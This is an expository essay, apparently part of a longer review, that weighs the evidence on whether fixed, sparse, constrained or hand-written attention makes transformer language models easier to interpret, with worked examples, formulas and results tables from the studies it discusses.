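Evidence from translation suggests that when attention is fixed, other parts of the model take over some of its work and the rest is no longer done. In the models of You and colleagues, the feed-forward networks seem to have taken over part of it, since removing them did more damage when self-attention was fixed. Raganato and colleagues suspected that a strong decoder might likewise make up for fixed attention in the encoder, but their evidence is mixed. From German to English, fixing seven heads lowered the score by 0.70 points with one decoder layer and 0.38 with six, but from English to German it lowered the score slightly less with one layer than with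 six.

Most of the learned heads that You and colleagues examined focused on nearby words. Where a fixed bell curve can produce the same focus, the model can do without the trained query and key matrices, with little loss in translation quality and no need for another component to compensate. BLEU scores can't show how much easier this makes the model to understand, because they measure how much translation depends on a component, not how hard that component is to interpret.

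### What a defender can still claim

A defender can accept all this and reply that less remains to be explained once the routing of information is known. Some evidence suggests that routing is a large part of what a model has to learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which the correct attention pattern is known. On one task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but training converged in under 1,000 when the researchers pushed every head's attention scores towards the correct pattern.

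So supplying the routing can reduce what a model has to learn. But the experiment measured how fast models learn, not how well people understand them, and it relied on knowing the correct pattern. Designers of translation or language models usually don't know the correct pattern, and for many tasks it changes with the text.

Fixed weights also can't carry hidden information about the text, as the learned weights did in Bai and colleagues' film-review experiment. The pattern is the same for every review, so an auditor can rule this out without testing.

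The best reply is that knowing a fixed attention pattern in advance lets us rule out some influences. If a head gives a word zero weight in every text, that word can't affect the head's output, whatever the rest of the network has learned. This holds even for texts nobody has tried yet, which no collection of learned attention maps can guarantee. Rudin similarly argues that a judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

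The guarantee weakens with depth. Suppose that each position can draw only on itself and one neighbour on either side. After one layer it can contain information from 3 tokens, after six layers from 13, and after twelve from 25. In general, a window that reaches $w$ tokens in each direction covers

$$2Lw + 1$$

tokens after $L$ layers. The English sentences in the German translation data of You and colleagues averaged 28.5 tokens, so twelve such layers would let a word in the middle draw on most of the sentence.

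The guarantee also requires weights of exactly zero. Equal weights don't exclude any tokens. A bell curve gives a token four places from its centre a weight of about 0.0001, so that token can still affect the result. When You and colleagues cut their curves off after three tokens, the BLEU score fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so strict limits can have little effect on translation quality. However, their best models kept learned cross-attention, which can draw on any position in the source sentence, so limiting what each encoder state contains doesn't limit which source words affect the translation.

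Ruling out a word's influence is harmful when that word ought to matter. The models with fixed attention fell further behind the learned model on subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew. A short window is most useful to an auditor when there is an independent reason to think distant words are irrelevant.

### The experiment that would decide

One could test the claim by training pairs of models that differ only in whether their attention is fixed or learned, then measuring how well people or programs predict each model's output. The predictors would see a text and the model's output for it, then predict how that output would change if a word were replaced, deleted or moved. Their score would depend on both the direction and the size of the change they predicted.

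Such a comparison needs several controls. Both models should perform equally well, since a model that can no longer look things up may be easier to predict only because it does less. Sentiment classification would be a suitable starting point. Each design needs several training runs because learned attention can vary between runs. Some predictors should not see the attention weights, so that the comparison shows how much the weights help. All predictors should have the same amount of time and the same access to the rest of the model.

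The experiment has to include access to the rest of the model, because the defender claims that fixed weights make the rest easier to understand. A test of the maps alone would be unfair to fixed attention. With equal weights, the map is the same whether someone replaces "awful" with "superb" or with "dreadful", so it can't help anyone predict which replacement will change the verdict.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) provides precedents for the scoring. It measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The results would probably have to be reported task by task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the dispute over attention and concludes that the conflicting evaluations offer no guarantee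 that holds regardless of the task.

Several studies have parts of this design. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier with equal attention weights and with learned ones, but they didn't ask whether either version was easier to predict. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One spreads its attention widely, while the other, trained for sparse attention, attends first to the digits being added and then to the carry if there is one. However, both models learned their attention, and a map that looks clearer may not lead to better predictions.

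*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer by using attention patterns to forecast which rule a trained model will follow on new kinds of input. Patterns that track the nested structure of the input predicted that a model would follow a rule based on nesting, and they improved on forecasts from the training settings alone. They did so even when the patterns did not directly implement the rule.

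This result counts somewhat against fixed attention. Learned patterns could be a clue because they differed between models, whereas models built with the same fixed weights all have the same attention map, whichever rule they have learned. But the study included no models with fixed attention, so it can't show whether knowing the routing in advance would have made up for losing that clue. None of the studies of fixed attention described so far has made the full comparison either, so the claim about whole models has not been tested directly.

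## Attention that depends on the input but is built to be readable

Fixed attention can't retrieve a word whose position changes from text to text, so many language tasks need weights that depend on the input. Some designers have tried to make that dependence easier to follow by limiting which words can receive weight, changing what the weights multiply, or writing the rule for the weights by hand.

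### Weights of exactly zero

A softmax gives every word some weight, so an attention map never rules a word out. Sparsemax is a replacement that can return exact zeros. Of all the non-negative weights that add up to 1, it picks those closest to the raw scores. This amounts to subtracting one threshold $\tau$ from every score and setting anything negative to zero:

$$\alpha_t = \max(0,\; e_t - \tau)$$

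The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. In "the film awful", the scores were 2.00, 0.05 and 0.75, so $\tau$ is 1.00 and "the" gets all the weight. If "the" had scored 1.00 instead, $\tau$ would be 0.375 and the weights would be 0.625, 0 and 0.375. Any word that scores at least 1 below the highest gets a weight of 0.

Hard attention goes further and passes only selected words to the classifier. An all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, so these models rely on random sampling and are harder to train. Treviso and Martins (2020) compared the options in recurrent classifiers in *The Explanation Game*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

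| Attention | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.2 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Sparsemax | 86.3 | 91.5 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| Hard, older method | 82.0 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Hard, newer method | 84.1 | 91.1 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| None (word counts only) | 82.5 | 89.0 | 95.6 | 68.8 |

Sparsemax costs almost nothing, while the older hard method does worse than counting words on two of the four datasets.

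Treviso and Martins compared explanations by treating them as messages. An explainer sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", a simple word-counting classifier that has to predict the model's output from those words alone. Explanations based on attention did better than those based on gradients or erasure. However, this test measures how well the words convey the prediction, and Treviso and Martins themselves call it a criterion of plausibility. A recurrent network that has processed a whole review could put its attention weight on "superb" even if its prediction came from other words. Treviso and Martins also knew that an explainer might send the prediction in code, so when they trained an explainer and a layperson together, they banned common function words from the messages and limited how often the explainer had access to the prediction.

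In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) asked whether attention that puts weight on only a few positions also identifies a few influential words. They trained LSTMs and small two-layer transformers on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau between attention weights and gradients, first for the words and then for the hidden states that the weights multiply.

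| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax → sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax → sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, hockey or baseball | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, hockey or baseball | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

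With an LSTM, ranking the hidden states by sparse attention weight agrees almost perfectly with ranking them by gradient, partly because a state with a weight of zero also has a gradient of zero, so both rankings put it last. Meister and colleagues also measured how widely each hidden state draws on the words of the text, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. The averages ran from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. A zero weight therefore rules out a hidden state, but the word at that position may still affect the output through other states.

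Meister and colleagues also suspect that sparsity makes attention less useful as an explanation, perhaps because the encoder responds by mixing words more. The evidence for this is mixed. On IMDB the correlation with the words fell as they increased sparsity, but on SST the LSTM's correlation rose. Sparsemax also slightly reduced the mixing in five of six comparisons. They take other results to mean that the words' influence spreads out as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they print are negative, which would mean that it becomes more concentrated. Their safer conclusion is that sparse weights have not been shown to help find influential words.

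Attention can also highlight the wrong part of the input when no encoder mixes the parts together. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses artificial examples, each made of nine segments, only one of which determines the label. The model scored each segment by itself and classified the weighted average of the segments. In two cases, trained models reached 100% accuracy but gave the relevant segment the highest score only about 67% of the time.

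In one of them, the network had learned to score one of the three classes below the background. When a segment of that class appeared, most of the weight went to the background, and the classifier learned to assign such blends to that class. An image classifier that worked like this might label a picture "dog" and highlight a patch of blue sky. The map would correctly show what entered the sum, but the classifier would have inferred "dog" from the absence of the other classes. Pandey and colleagues report that training methods that encourage sparsity reduced such errors, though their task guarantees that only one segment matters, and this is true of few real texts.

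### Copying words before they mix

If mixing is the main problem, a designer can stop attention from copying mixed vectors. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, keep two vectors at each position. The token stream $X_T$ holds the word's starting vector and never changes. The context stream $X_E$ starts at zero and collects everything the layers add:

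$$X_E^{(l)} = X_E^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(Q, K, X_T) + \mathrm{FFN}(X_T + X_E)$$

The model adds the two streams only to predict the next word. The value vectors always come from $X_T$, so even in the fifth layer, a weight on "key" multiplies a vector that belongs to "key" alone. The heatmap's labels are therefore correct in every layer. But the queries and keys are computed from both streams, so it is no easier than before to say why a head attends to that word. The feed-forward networks also take both streams as input and can transform whatever attention has copied.

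Kerce and Fox trained four six-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Their main design also keeps the attention heads from mixing.

| Design | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Unchanging token stream | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| The same, with separate heads (main design) | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| The same, with separate feed-forward networks too | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

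The main design's loss corresponds to a perplexity about 10% higher than the standard model's, although it has 17% fewer parameters. Heads with similar functions were easier to find in the main design. In "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it", one head linked "it" to "key" with a weight of 0.30 for one order of the nouns and 0.41 for the other. The best heads for such pronouns were all in the middle layers, while the standard model's were scattered. But the top head was only slightly more accurate, identifying the right noun 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the standard model's best.

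Kerce and Fox tested whether the heads do separate jobs by switching off those that mainly track position and checking whether the model still attended more to the usable object (the key) than to the container (the box). They report a standardised effect of −0.16 for the main design and contrast it with −0.67 for "entangled baselines", but the −0.67 comes from their own most constrained design. The standard transformer's effect was −0.30.

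When some heads were switched off, the main design's average preference for the usable object fell by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. The standardised effect understates this loss because the preference was weak and variable to begin with. The preference is a difference between attention weights, so the experiment measured how switching off some heads changes those weights, but not how the weights affect the words that the model predicts.

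### Values on a readable scale

Weights say little without the vectors they multiply, and Oskin tries to make those vectors readable while leaving the attention map as it is. The basic version passes each value through a sigmoid:

$$V = \sigma(XW_V)$$

Each component of a value vector now lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as how strongly some feature is present at that word. Suppose a component detects harsh judgements and equals 0.02 at "the", 0.05 at "film" and 0.98 at "awful". With the original weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, the head's output for this component is 0.014 + 0.005 + 0.196, or 0.215. "Awful" supplies 91% of that output with only a fifth of the weight, and a reader can see both the weight and the value behind its contribution.

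A sigmoid alone doesn't produce readable features, so Oskin added training penalties that push the components towards 0 or towards either end of the 0-to-1 scale. In models with 125 million parameters, between 38% and 62% of the components became selective, meaning they varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 for most words. Roughly half of those examined had a clear meaning, such as people or economic topics. Many of the others did not vary with the text.

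The effect on accuracy depends on how many heads have bounded values. Bounding all of them lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 25.4% to between 21.4% and 23.1%. With half of them bounded, accuracy ranged from 22.6% to 26.5%. Oskin trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A second version builds logical combinations, such as "A and not B", into the values. Oskin joined it to feed-forward networks made of similar operations, and the combined model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin traces this to one feed-forward unit that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negations. No attention head contributed more than 0.77 to the score of "worst", while the largest feed-forward unit contributed 2.14. About two-thirds of the attention components in this model were constant.

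This example is weaker evidence for the design than it appears. Oskin names the units after training, based on the words they promote, and the design was supposed to make this kind of interpretation unnecessary. He finds similar superlative and negative units in an ordinary transformer the same way. The example also breaks down one of the model's predictions but doesn't test what the model would have predicted without those units. Oskin measured how selective the components are, which reflects readability more than faithfulness.

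### A penalty for crossing phrases, and the claim that no gap remains

Another approach is to discourage attention from crossing the boundaries between phrases. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, divides a text into blocks of 2 to 10 tokens, placing boundaries where neighbouring tokens have dissimilar vectors. The training objective then charges for attention between blocks:

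$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell \sum_{h,i,j} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\; d\big(\text{block}(i), \text{block}(j)\big), \qquad \lambda_\ell = \left(\frac{\ell}{11}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual prediction error, $d$ is the distance between two blocks, and $\ell$ numbers the 12 layers from 0 to 11. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the penalty in the last layers. With $\beta = 5$ the penalty is 0.02 in layer 5 and 1 in layer 11.

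Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a book he had written, using five training runs for each setting.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Share of attention that keeps to the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 |
| Mostly in the last layers ($\beta = 5$) | 7.87 | 0.194 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 7.96 | 0.363 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 8.30 | 0.432 |
| Equal in all layers | 9.27 | 0.509 |

Diederich recommends $\beta = 5$ because it raises perplexity by only 4%. Judging by the last column, the increase is probably this small because the model hardly follows the blocks. In his sample sentence, the share is 0.62 in the first layer, which has no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, which has the full one. He describes the low share as useful flexibility. He also writes that analysts could prove certain flows of information impossible in such a model, but a penalty only discourages attention between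 blocks without forbidding any of it.

The sample sentence is about a neural network that detected suspicious activity in a brain scan and triggered a safety alert. At the final full stop, the last layer gives 58.4% of its attention to the block "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model bases a safety decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. But that block contains the first token, where attention sinks usually form, so the weight may have nothing to do with neural networks. The model was also only predicting the token after the full stop, not making a safety decision.

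Diederich nevertheless argues that the usual objections to attention maps no longer apply. The penalty shapes the weights during training, and the weights are used to compute the output, so he says "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". He asserts this without testing it, since he measured only perplexity and the shape of the attention. He acknowledges that these measurements don't assess how much the maps help people understand the model, which would require human studies.

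### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), supplies terms for testing that assertion. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the importance scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the output score and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the explanation predicts, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$ for some small tolerance $\xi$.
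- **Validity:** the intervention puts the model in a state that its training prepared it for. Otherwise the test may only reveal how the model behaves when confused.

They list a separate condition, nativeness, which requires the quantities in the explanation to be part of the computation. Diederich establishes nativeness but treats it as agreement. Attention weights are native to every model that uses them, including the classifiers in which Jain and Wallace found them to be poor explanations.

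In the three-word review, the weight of 0.70 on "the" is native, but it fails agreement as a measure of support for the negative verdict, because removing the word makes the verdict stronger.

Multiplying each word's weight by its push better predicts the effect of one intervention, deleting that word's term from the sum. The product for "awful" is −0.600, and deleting its term raises the score by exactly 0.600. But the remaining weights then add up to 0.80, which never happened in training, so the intervention isn't valid. Rescaling the weights brings the state closer to those seen in training but makes the prediction much worse. For "the", the product predicts a fall of 0.035, and the actual fall is about 1.39. An importance score can therefore be exact for one intervention and badly wrong for another, so anyone who calls a score faithful has to specify the intervention.

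Madsen and colleagues built their conditions into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which makes it more than 60 times the size of Diederich's and Oskin's models. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens. It has therefore seen many texts with missing words, and masking one to see what changes is a valid intervention. The importance of token $i$ for an output $y$ is simply the measured effect:

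$$\ell_y(\text{text}) - \ell_y(\text{text with token } i \text{ masked})$$

By definition, this score matches the effect of masking a single token. It does not necessarily predict the effect of masking two tokens together, which can matter when either one alone would have been enough to produce the output.

A second explanation comes from a module between the transformer and the output layer, which splits the score into contributions from human-readable concepts and a remainder:

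$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Because the score is a plain sum, the effect of changing a concept is exactly predictable from that module onwards. Madsen and colleagues have a separate condition for whether the concept's label is accurate. If a component labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its label can be misleading even when its contribution is exact.

Neither explanation uses attention weights. The attention layers beneath the concept module are no more readable than in other models, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim otherwise. Their largest model came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, the concept module reduced performance by a roughly constant amount over a thousandfold range of computing power. This is much better evidence about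 lost performance than there is for the other designs, but it applies only to explanations that bypass the attention map.

### Writing the weights by hand

The most readable designs do not train attention at all. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote the parameters of small transformers directly in code. The agents could revise a model after testing its accuracy, but the rules forbade any training.

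One task is to reverse the order of three three-letter words, so that "cat_dog_pig=" produces "pig_dog_cat". The model has a single attention head that works as a pointer. The characters of the prompt occupy slots 1 to 12, and each slot's key is its own number. If $i$ counts the characters of the answer from zero, the query is

$$q_i = 9 + i - 8\left\lfloor \frac{i}{4} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The score of a slot is minus the squared distance between its number and the query, and the slot with the highest score gets a weight of 1.

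| Part of the answer | $i$ | Query | Characters copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0, 1, 2 | 9, 10, 11 | p, i, g |
| Separator | 3 | 12 | "=", which the model reads as "_" |
| Second word | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | d, o, g |
| Separator | 7 | 8 | _ |
| Third word | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | c, a, t |

For the sixth character of the answer, $i$ is 5 and the query is 9 + 5 − 8 = 6. Slot 6 scores 0, its neighbours score −1 and all other slots score lower, so the head copies the "o" from slot 6. The output layer picks the character whose number is closest to the copied number.

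In this model the attention map is a complete explanation, because the head copies a single unmixed character and nothing after it combines that character with any other. Changing "dog" to "dug" changes the answer in exactly one place. But the query depends only on position, so this is still fixed attention. It works because the correct slot is the same for every prompt, and it would fail on a four-letter word.

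The agents also wrote rule-based attention, where the weights respond to the content. One task was to sort questions into six types, such as questions about people, places or numbers. The model's first block detects about 400 written patterns, and the last position then attends to the pattern with the highest value of

$$300 \times \text{priority} - 3 \times \text{position}$$

Questions have at most 80 characters, so position can change this value by at most 240, which is only enough to decide between patterns of equal priority. In "Who discovered the reason for tides?", an opening "who" outranks "reason", so all the attention goes to "Who" and the model classifies the question as being about a person. A reader can see which pattern was chosen from the attention map and which patterns it outranked from the priority list. When no pattern matches, the model gives a default answer and the map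 is not informative.

This question model classified 87.3% of new questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three agents, also wrote models that scored 100% on 2,000 new examples of each of 13 exact tasks with known algorithms, including sorting, multiplication and finding greatest common divisors. Its models did much better than always giving the most common answer on sentiment and on inference between sentences, but worse on recognising paraphrases. The smallest perfect models for the exact tasks had a median of 166 parameters, while the language models had about 190,000, many of them in lists of written patterns.

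Mehta and colleagues also tested how well an AI reader could understand the models. Claude described each model in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt the model from that description alone. The rebuilt models were perfect on all the exact tasks, but so were control models that Claude wrote without a description, so accuracy on these tasks is little evidence of understanding. Size is better evidence, because the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the controls had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models' results on individual examples correlated with the originals' at 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the controls. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to measuring whether someone who understands the description can predict what the model will do.

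Learned attention can be just as readable if the model is small enough. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and two-component vectors. It reads numbers from 0 to 10 and, after a plus sign, must repeat the most recent even number, so the correct output for "5 3 8 7 +" is 8. The trained model made almost no errors. With 12 possible tokens and 8 positions, there are only 96 queries and 96 keys, few enough to plot on one page. The queries for the plus sign lie near the keys for even numbers and far from those for odd ones, and the position vectors favour recent numbers. The model therefore selects numbers by their content, which a constant attention pattern can't do. GPT-2's vectors have 768 components, so they can't be plotted this way.

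Even complete knowledge of the weights doesn't make them measures of influence, as one of the written multiplication models shows. To find 6 × 12345, the head at the "6" gives each digit of 12345 a weight proportional to 6 times its place value, from 60,000 for the first digit to 6 for the last. The multiplication sign gets a score so high that, by comparison, its share is about $10^{17}$. The weighted sum of the digits is then

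$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 1 + 6{,}000 \times 2 + 600 \times 3 + 60 \times 4 + 6 \times 5}{10^{17}} = \frac{74{,}070}{10^{17}}$$

and the model multiplies it by $10^{17}$ to get the right answer, 74,070. The multiplication sign holds more than 99.9999999999% of the attention and contributes nothing, because its value is zero. The five digits that determine the answer share less than a trillionth.
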